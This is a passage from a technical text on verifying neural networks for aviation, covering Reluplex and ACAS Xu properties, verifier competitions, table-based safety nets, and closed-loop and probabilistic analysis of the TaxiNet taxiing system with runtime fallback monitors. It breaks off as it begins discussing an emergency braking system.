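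Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input, *x*, and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(*x*)
- h₂ = ReLU(−*x*)
- *y* = h₁ + h₂

(They describe the output as identical to the input. That is true for the positive inputs in their example, but these equations give the absolute value of *x*.)

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. A quick method is to put a limit on each neuron separately. Neither h₁ nor h₂ can exceed 1, so *y* cannot exceed 2. This is correct but not good enough, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons cannot both be large at once. Splitting the problem into cases takes care of that:

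| h₁ | h₂ | Possible values of *x* | *y* | Can *y* exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | *x* | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −*x* | No |
| Active | Active | 0 | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | No |

These four cases include every possible input, so the property holds for all of them, and no amount of testing could have established that.

Verification is difficult because *n* neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

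Their program, Reluplex, therefore splits only when it has to. It lets a neuron's output temporarily mismatch its sum, then corrects the mismatch. Suppose we want to know whether *y* can reach 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises *y* to 0.5. To make the addition correct, it raises the output of h₁ to 0.5. That output no longer matches the neuron's sum, so Reluplex raises the sum, and with it *x*, to 0.5. The sum for h₂ is now −0.5, so its output stays at zero. All the values are now consistent, so *y* can reach 0.5 when *x* = 0.5, and Reluplex found this without splitting.

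In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also tightened the limits on every neuron as it ran. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, these limits often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### Ten properties of the prototype

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one. The times in this table are totals for the searches that finished.

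| | Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold | 7.8 |
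| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
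| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

The finished searches took about ten days in total. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

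### From hours to seconds

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which gives each program a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven programs that completed the contest. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first. It won again in 2026 against twelve others, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN starts with limits like the 2 in the small example, but much tighter, and splits into cases only where they are too loose. Graphics processors let it work on many cases at once.

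The 2026 contest included 186 cases, each pairing an ACAS Xu network with one of the ten properties. Three programs settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per case, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The program PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 cases, which apparently tested property 1 on each of the networks. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network for that property, though on different hardware.

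Other networks in the contest were much larger, with mixed results:

| Type of network | Parameters | Cases | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Difficulty depends on the type of network and the range of inputs, since a narrow range leaves fewer neurons that could be either active or inactive. Some of the VGG16 cases allow only one pixel to change. The image cases generally concern small changes to one picture, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters.

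The verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and a newcomer gave 955, partly because of a late bug. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had created it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

An authority would therefore need some way to check a verifier's answers. If the verifier reports that a property fails, anyone can easily confirm this by running the network on the counterexample. A verifier usually provides nothing comparable when it reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce a proof that other software can check.

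### What the ten properties leave out

Even a perfect verifier checks only the properties people specify, and those properties can be wrong. Property 2 seemed reasonable, yet 35 of the 36 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues report that the developers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples helped people discover that the property was at fault.

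A missing property is harder to discover, and the ten properties leave large gaps. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast. Measured against the full range of each input, these conditions make up about one part in 40 million of the input space. They are particularly dangerous conditions, but the proof does not cover the rest of the space. Only Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and it was one of the properties on which Reluplex ran out of time.

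### Exact proofs and rounded calculations

Most proofs of this kind treat the network's calculations as exact, so they do not cover the rounding errors of a flight computer. Verifiers usually introduce rounding errors too. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

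Rounding has caused trouble in the competition as well. Organisers used to accept counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one program could correctly prove a property while another was credited with refuting it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs and fixed which software runs the network. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still give different results on another computer.

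A margin of safety can close this gap. Suppose engineers can show that the flight computer's scores never differ from the exact ones by more than ε, a kind of limit that Valot and colleagues propose for converted networks. If a verifier then proves that the right advisory beats every other by more than 2ε, rounding cannot change the choice. Some verifiers, including PyRAT, which came third in both contests, can also allow for rounding directly, but PyRAT's developers now claim this only for ordinary processors, not graphics processors.

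### From single decisions to whole encounters

Avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, and a proof about a network's output covers only one. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Not reporting "clear of conflict" is correct, but it is too late to avoid a collision unless the networks have already given a useful advisory. The networks could also satisfy property 3 by alternating between strong left and strong right, which would keep the aircraft flying roughly straight at the intruder.

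*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the missing evidence as a proof that no collision can happen, whatever the starting positions of the two aircraft. Such a proof requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes both the aircraft's response to each advisory and the network's response to the new situation.

As a simplified example, suppose an intruder in level flight will pass our aircraft in six seconds, and our aircraft is between 0 and 40 feet above it. We want the two aircraft to be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass.

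1. A verifier shows that the network advises a climb everywhere in this range.
2. The aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second, so after one second the gap is between 25 and 65 feet.
3. The analysis repeats these two steps for each new range. After three seconds, the gap is between 75 and 115 feet.
4. The verifier now finds that the network might advise "clear of conflict" somewhere in this range. The analysis must allow for an aircraft that levels off at 75 feet, so it cannot yet rule out a near collision.
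5. Engineers split the range at 100 feet and run the verifier on each half. If the network always advises a climb below 100 feet and levels off only above it, both halves are safe.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) carried out a full analysis of this type in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They created two simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X systems because some of the originals were still in development and not publicly available. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents. Stefani and colleagues used VCAS in their coverage study. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis verified that the networks in both systems were safe.

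This is much closer than the ten properties to what a safety assessment needs, because "no near collision" is a requirement on the whole system, and engineers do not have to guess which individual decisions matter. The result still depends on assumptions about how the aircraft fly. In the simplified encounter, a pilot who waited three seconds before climbing would gain at most 75 feet, so an aircraft that started level with the intruder would fall short of the 100-foot target even if every advisory was correct.

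### Storing the answers that the network gets wrong

Another approach uses the table itself as the requirement. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a "safety net", which combines a network with a small extract from the table. Before the system enters service, engineers compare the network with the table everywhere and store the table's answer wherever the two differ. In flight, the program checks this store first and uses the network only if the store has no answer.

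That first study, as Christensen and colleagues summarise it, covered only encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation and flew at fixed speeds, which left three inputs to vary. Damour and colleagues divided the possible values of these inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, using the table's grid values as the edges. For each box, a verifier had to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. A fast verifier handled the easier boxes, and slower ones, including Reluplex, tried the rest. The two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%.

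If no verifier could settle a box, the engineers stored the table's answer for it in the safety net, so an unfinished search only used some extra memory. By contrast, when Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, it was still unknown whether the network was safe.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS and released them publicly. They first trained networks of many shapes and found that three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. Training the networks to output the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores also helped. In smaller networks, this reduced the typical error rate by at least a factor of ten.

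The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), which are slightly larger than megabytes. The numbers of stored answers are estimates from the agreement rates.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
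| Stored answers | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored answers | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS networks give the correct answer at almost 98% of the grid points, but the remaining 2% take up more than 99% of the memory, partly because the storage format uses about 280 bytes for each stored answer. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

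The paper compares its totals with the 4 gibibytes (4,096 MiB) that a table-based ACAS X would need, which makes the HCAS safety net about 860 times smaller and the VCAS one about 18 times smaller. This comparison favors the safety nets, because HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. One byte can record the best advisory at a grid point, so a plain list of advisories would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets that replace them, although the VCAS safety net would be smaller than its list if stored in the compact format.

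Compression should be more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a complete ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. But a network would have more to learn from such a table and might make more mistakes. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method, not a forecast of a real system's size.

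### Boxes and grid points

In the two studies of safety nets, Damour and colleagues proved agreement throughout each box, including the situations between the table's grid points, while Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows why this matters. Its output is 1 when *x* is −1 or 1, but falls to 0 halfway between. If the table had entries only at −1 and 1, and both were 1, checking only those points would show perfect agreement and miss the dip. A verifier that examined the whole interval would find it.

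Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by never running the network between grid points. In flight, the program rounds each input to the nearest grid value before consulting the stored answers or the network, so it always gives the table's advisory for the rounded situation. But the rounding can be considerable. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees for the intruder's direction, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 11,000 feet, a 4.5-degree error puts the intruder about 860 feet from its true position.

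When an input falls between grid points, the original table-based systems interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points instead of rounding the input. A system that rounds can give different advisories from one that interpolates, even if both use the same table. The closed-loop analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer would also need repeating, because the networks it verified received unrounded inputs. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous ranges for future work.

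Checking grid points has one advantage over a proof about boxes, which is that engineers can run the actual flight software on the actual flight computer for every one of the finitely many points. The comparison then includes any rounding errors in the network's calculations. Christensen and colleagues did their check on a workstation, where a VCAS answer takes about 46 microseconds on the main processor. At that speed, all 36.5 million points would take less than half an hour. Even a much slower avionics computer could probably finish in a reasonable time.

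### Why nobody has to understand the network

The argument for a safety net doesn't depend on how the network produces its answers or how accurate they are. If the network were wrong everywhere, engineers would store the entire table and the system would still give the right advisories. A more accurate network only reduces the memory needed. Knowing what its neurons represent might help developers train a smaller network, but it would add nothing to the safety argument.

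The contract's assumption is that the inputs lie within the table's range, which a simple check can confirm in flight. Its guarantee is that the network gives the same advisory as the table. This contract is stronger than those of the other learned components so far because it rules out unintended behaviour at every grid point. There are also no new inputs to prepare for, so the network should memorise the data. Christensen and colleagues used the whole table for both training and testing, which would normally be a serious mistake. They argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation with a gap of zero.

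EASA's level C limit would still apply to such a component. That seems hard to justify here, because engineers can check the network's output for every possible rounded input against the specification.

The method depends on two conditions, the first of which is a small number of inputs. Each VCAS network has four, and their combinations already produce about four million grid points. Each added input multiplies that number, just as each added parameter multiplied the number of cells in input coverage, so the method is infeasible for camera images.

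The second condition is that people trust the table, because a safety net reproduces the table's mistakes as faithfully as its correct answers. Engineers can check whether any single entry makes sense, but nobody can review millions of them by hand. Their confidence has to come from the method that produced the table, including its assumptions about how aircraft move and how much worse a near collision is than a needless turn. People chose those assumptions and can explain them. Designers of a safety net therefore still rely on an understandable explanation of the system's behavior, though it explains the table rather than the network.

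## A camera-guided taxiing system verified in parts

Storing a network's wrong answers works for collision avoidance because the network has few inputs and engineers have a table to compare it with. TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing, has many inputs and no such table. It is part of an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the centreline, in degrees. An ordinary controller uses these two estimates to steer, and the process repeats with a new picture after the aircraft moves.

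Boeing's safety requirements were that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centreline and that its heading error not exceed 35 degrees. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and found average errors of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. These averages do not show whether the aircraft would stay on the taxiway, which depends on when the errors happen, how long they last and how the controller responds.

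### Why "correct on every image" is not a usable requirement

The programs that verified the ACAS Xu networks need a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Engineers could write the ACAS Xu inputs as ranges, but for TaxiNet they would have to define, in pixel values, every picture that a camera on a taxiway might take. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe this as defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". (The first author is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) The camera can take countless different pictures from one position, depending on the light, the weather, the skid marks and the dirt on the lens.

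The requirement would also have to specify the right answer for each picture, but a program that could calculate that answer from any picture would already do what TaxiNet does.

Engineers can specify a small region around one photograph, for example every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes building a contract from many such regions. A program groups similar training examples that share an answer, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives that answer throughout the region around each group. A run-time guard takes over for any input outside the proved regions. The method produced 177 proved regions for ACAS Xu, but 52 of the proofs rule out only particular wrong advisories.

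Their camera example, a car that must stop within three seconds of a red light, was only an illustration. A TaxiNet picture has 216,000 colour values, compared with five inputs for ACAS Xu, so almost every new picture would probably fall outside the proved regions, leaving the guard in control most of the time.

### Safety from a limit on the error

Assume-guarantee reasoning, the method behind the altitude signal example, does not require a description of the pictures. The argument has three steps:

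1. Under conditions *E*, component A guarantees *G*.
2. The rest of the system is safe as long as *G* holds.
3. The whole system is therefore safe under *E*.

In the taxiing system, component A is the camera and the network together, so the guarantee *G* concerns only the true position and the estimate, which are both ordinary numbers. The conditions *E* might include daylight, a dry surface and the aircraft being on the taxiway.

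A simplified steering loop shows how this works. Let *p* be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the centreline in metres, with negative values to the left, and let *q* be the network's estimate of *p*. Once a second, the controller moves the aircraft back towards the centreline by a fifth of the estimated distance:

new *p* = *p* − 0.2*q*

Suppose the camera and network guarantee that *q* is always within 2 metres of *p*. In the worst case, the error pushes the aircraft 0.4 metres the wrong way, so:

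|new *p*| ≤ 0.8|*p*| + 0.4

An aircraft at the edge of the taxiway, 8 metres from the centreline, is at most 6.8 metres from it one second later and at most 2.6 metres after ten seconds. The aircraft never leaves the taxiway, and the proof of this does not involve the pixels in the camera images.

The estimates are reliable only while the aircraft is on the taxiway, and the aircraft stays there only if the estimates are reliable. The proof avoids circularity by working forward in time. The aircraft starts on the taxiway, so the first estimate is good. That keeps the aircraft on the taxiway a second later, so the next estimate is good too, and so on. If an estimate breaks the guarantee, the proof no longer covers what follows.

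A real contract also has to limit the heading error. Katz and colleagues use a controller that sets the steering angle in degrees to −0.74 times the estimated distance minus 0.44 times the estimated heading. If the heading estimate is always 5 degrees too high, the aircraft will settle about 3 metres from the centreline, where the two terms cancel, even if every distance estimate is perfect.

### The weakest requirement that is still enough

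The 2-metre guarantee is stricter than safety requires. In the simplified loop, the aircraft's next position is on the taxiway whenever *q* lies between 5(*p* − 8) and 5(*p* + 8).

| True position | Estimates that keep the aircraft on the taxiway |
|---|---|
| On the centreline | 40 metres left to 40 metres right |
| 4 metres right | 20 metres left to 60 metres right |
| 8 metres right, at the edge | 0 to 80 metres right |

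When the aircraft is on the centreline, almost any single estimate from the network is harmless. At the right-hand edge, the network only has to avoid placing the aircraft left of centre. This is the weakest assumption for the loop, meaning that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if and only if the network satisfies it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated this calculation for the taxiing system:

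1. They divided distance and heading into bands, and described the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states.
2. They let the network's estimate take any value at any time, as if it could be arbitrarily wrong.
3. A program found every sequence of estimates that could take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.
4. The program excluded those sequences, and the remaining ones formed the weakest assumption.

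With three bands each for distance and heading, the controller and aircraft together had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 distance bands, the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The program also produced requirements for individual positions. One applies when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right. The network meets this requirement if it reports the position and heading correctly, or if it reports that the aircraft is on the right but pointing roughly straight ahead, or near the centre but pointing right. All three reports make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command in that position.

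These requirements restore some of the traceability that a network normally lacks. Reviewers can read each requirement, and engineers can trace it to the rule about staying on the taxiway, but nobody can trace it down to the network's weights. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their industry partner uses such requirements to help specify the network.

TaxiNet does not meet this one reliably. According to the error frequencies published with the study, it gives one of the three acceptable reports only about 74% of the time. The three-band model is crude because it counts any further move to the right from the outer band as leaving the taxiway. Even so, the result reveals a specific weakness that is not visible in the average error of 1.2 metres.

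### Probabilities in place of the camera and network

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the weakest assumption. Their closed-loop study calculates the probability of failure instead. It replaces the camera and network with a table showing how often the network gives each answer for each true state. This is the table for heading:

| True heading | Network reports left | Straight | Right |
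|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The study combines this table and a similar one for distance with a simple model of the controller and aircraft. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within a given number of steps.

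We can work out the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network often wrongly estimates that it is pointing left, so the controller turns it right with a probability of about 27%. After that turn, the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, and the probability of another right turn is about 3.7%. A second right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit, so the probability that it breaks the heading requirement within two steps is about 1% (0.27 × 0.037).

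This method works for a network of any size because the size of the table depends only on the number of possible answers. The percentages come from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they could do this for only four steps within a two-hour limit.

The table also shows that the network identifies the correct distance band for 84% of pictures taken near the centreline, but for only 36% in the far-right band and 25% in the far-left one. A single error limit would have to be loose enough for the worst band. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore divides the possible states into groups and calculates a separate statistical limit for each, which makes the safety analysis less pessimistic.

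### Errors that last

The probability calculation treats each picture as an independent draw from the same set of images. In practice, errors would come in bursts, as with the runway sign classifier.

Suppose glare makes the network in the simplified loop report that the aircraft is 5 metres left of the centreline, wherever it really is. Each such report moves the aircraft 1 metre to the right, so nine in a row would take an aircraft on the centreline off the taxiway. If 1% of reports are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of nine in a row is 10⁻¹⁸. But if the glare lasts ten seconds in every 1,000, 1% of reports are still wrong, and every episode takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

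In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of lighting, a lasting condition, by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline in two periods of 20 steps each, assuming that it starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time.

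| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of the original method, which pools all the images. That result is about ten times the correct figure for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for a dark day.

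Watson and colleagues also provide a rule for lighting that changes unpredictably. If the probability of failure in any one period is at most ε, whatever the lighting, then the probability of failure in *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Engineers must also show that each period leaves the aircraft in a state from which the same limit applies to the next. The method handles lighting well only because somebody identified it as important. Within each period, the method still treats errors as independent from one step to the next, so it would not account for a long skid mark that misleads the network in bright light.

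Safety mechanisms can depend on the same assumption of independence. The closed-loop study adds a check on the network's internal activations that rejects 17.9% of pictures. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up only after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections were independent, the probability of giving up would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But a picture taken a moment after a rejected one will probably be rejected too, so the system could give up far more often.

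A fixed limit on every error, such as the 2 metres in the simplified loop, avoids the problem because the proof holds for any sequence of errors within the limit. However, it is difficult to show that the camera and network always stay within it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built such limits from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove that the whole system is safe. The proofs are rigorous, but they depend on a limit that engineers have checked only on a sample of images.

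### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues tried to get closer to a proof about every picture. They trained a second network, a generator, to draw the view from a given position and heading. Its two other inputs account for differences between pictures taken at the same position, such as which part of a dashed centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the taxiing network produces a combined network that existing verifiers can handle, with four inputs instead of 128.

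The taxiing network in this study was much smaller than Boeing's and used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of a runway. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands in each cell. They then followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the closed-loop analysis of collision avoidance.

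They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error will stay on it. The aircraft will be near the centre within 16 seconds if its starting heading is within 10 degrees of straight. The proof covers every sequence of pictures that the generator can produce, so it holds even if errors are not independent.

The contract's assumption is now that the generator can produce any picture the real camera takes. Katz and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between each training image and the closest picture the generator could produce. This is a useful check on the generator, but it does not cover rain or another runway, because the training images included neither. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after finding that extreme values produced unrealistic pictures. That was reasonable, but it shows that the developers'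 judgement determines which pictures the proof covers.

Later work improved both the verification and the pictures. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several steps at once, which loses less precision than analysing them one at a time. With cells twice as high and wide as the originals, a two-step analysis could prove that the aircraft was safe after three seconds, which one-step methods could not do.

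In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the generator's abstract extra inputs with physical quantities, such as lighting. Engineers can then compare the range that the proof covers with the operational design domain, which was impossible when the extra inputs had no meaning. On taxiing images not used in training, a model with 50,000 parameters was more accurate than the earlier generator with 232,000.

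Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a car's emergency braking system instead of taxiing. Using an existing generator, they settled all 10,000 cells of the problem, including 3,868 that an earlier method had left undecided. The car was safe throughout 6,536 cells, and they found at least one failure in each of the others. They acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

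### A simple fallback for when the network is wrong

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes break its contract and prevent the consequences. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe;
- a simple, safe controller;
- a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in control.

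The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the simple controller, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presented a version that he and colleagues at Collins Aerospace had built for a Boeing taxiing system. The fallback is to slow down or stop. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

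| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's velocity over time | First choice |
| Conventional computer vision | Looks for the painted line | GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | Adds up the aircraft's acceleration over time | Neither of the others is available |

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume normal taxiing. One program selects the best available monitor, and another commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Cofer's team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

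The team tested the design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and steered at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The presentation gives no failure rates, so the tests show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail.

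A contract based on sampled images is least useful in these conditions, because the data does not represent them. The fallback does not depend on what the network learned, which is the best reply to the objection that a network's assumptions may not hold in service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a layer as a way to limit what the learned controller is allowed to do, without trying to make that controller fully verifiable.

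### What the monitor has to sense

The monitor must measure the quantity in the safety requirement, which here is the distance from the centreline. Its error must have a known limit, and it must intervene early enough for the fallback to work.

Suppose the monitor's estimate can be wrong by 1.5 metres, the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, and the aircraft is pointing 15 degrees away from the centreline. The monitor has to order a stop at the distance in the last row:

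| | Taxiing at 5 m/s | Taxiing at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled before the brakes act | 2.5 m | 1.25 m |
| Braking distance | 6.25 m | 1.56 m |
| Sideways drift while stopping | 2.3 m | 0.7 m |
| Allowance for the monitor's error | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Latest measured distance at which to stop | 4.2 m | 5.8 m |

At the slower speed, the aircraft can move further from the centreline before it has to stop, so Cofer's system has a command for slowing down, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. The monitor also needs the aircraft's heading. If the aircraft were pointing 35 degrees away from the centreline at the higher speed, it would drift 5 metres while stopping, so the monitor would have to intervene when it was only 1.5 metres off.

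As with the two sign-reading networks, the monitor's errors must not have the same cause as the network's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore argues for combining different algorithms or types of sensor. Cofer's monitors are diverse but not fully independent. The computer vision monitor relies on the painted line, so glare or worn paint could cause errors in both it and the network. The GPS monitor adds up velocity, so its errors accumulate. An error of 5 centimetres per second would become 3 metres after a minute. The system corrects this drift with the position from the computer vision monitor, so a mistake there could spread to the GPS monitor.

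Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that needs no extra sensors. It checks the network's sequence of estimates against the weakest assumption and aborts before a dangerous command takes effect. The monitor can do this because it calculates the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands the estimates have produced. In their model, this guarantees safety however wrong the network is, with no assumption about the pictures. But the guarantee depends on the model predicting exactly how the aircraft responds to each command. If a wheel slips on ice, the calculated position will be wrong, and the estimates may not reveal the error.

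Monitors can also stop the aircraft too often. For the two versions of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested, the probability of breaking the weakest assumption approached 1 as the aircraft taxied for longer, although it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version. The network's quality still matters because a poor network makes the system stop often, even though it doesn't make the system unsafe.

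Engineers might estimate the risk of using a system in a new environment before deploying it there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses data from one environment to calculate a limit on the probability of failure. The method then uses data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the same model still applies there. If that probability is low, the method reports low confidence in the original safety result. The researchers tested it on two simulated tasks, neither of which involved aircraft. The method could help an airline decide whether to use a taxiing system at another airport, if someone had already collected enough data there.

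Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, they probably can, because other sensors can measure the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. But his system used GPS both to monitor the network and as its preferred source of position, so the network is most useful when GPS is unavailable, which is when the monitoring is weakest. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so designers would need a fallback that can keep flying it safely.

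## An emergency braking system with error rates derived from aircraft hazards

The TaxiNet studies calculated how often an aircraft might leave the taxiway, but did not establish how rare this must be. Researchers working on an emergency braking system used the permitted failure rate to calculate the share of images that a network may get wrong. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presented the original assessment. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) corrected parts of it and extended it to the network's test data.

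### A second pair of eyes for the pilots

The system looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. A network checks each camera image, and a simple program confirms a sign once the network has found it in enough of 12 successive images. The system then warns the pilots. It can also brake, but Pai leaves braking out of the analysis. The network, the confirmation program and the software that prepares the images count as one component with its own requirements, much like an ML constituent.

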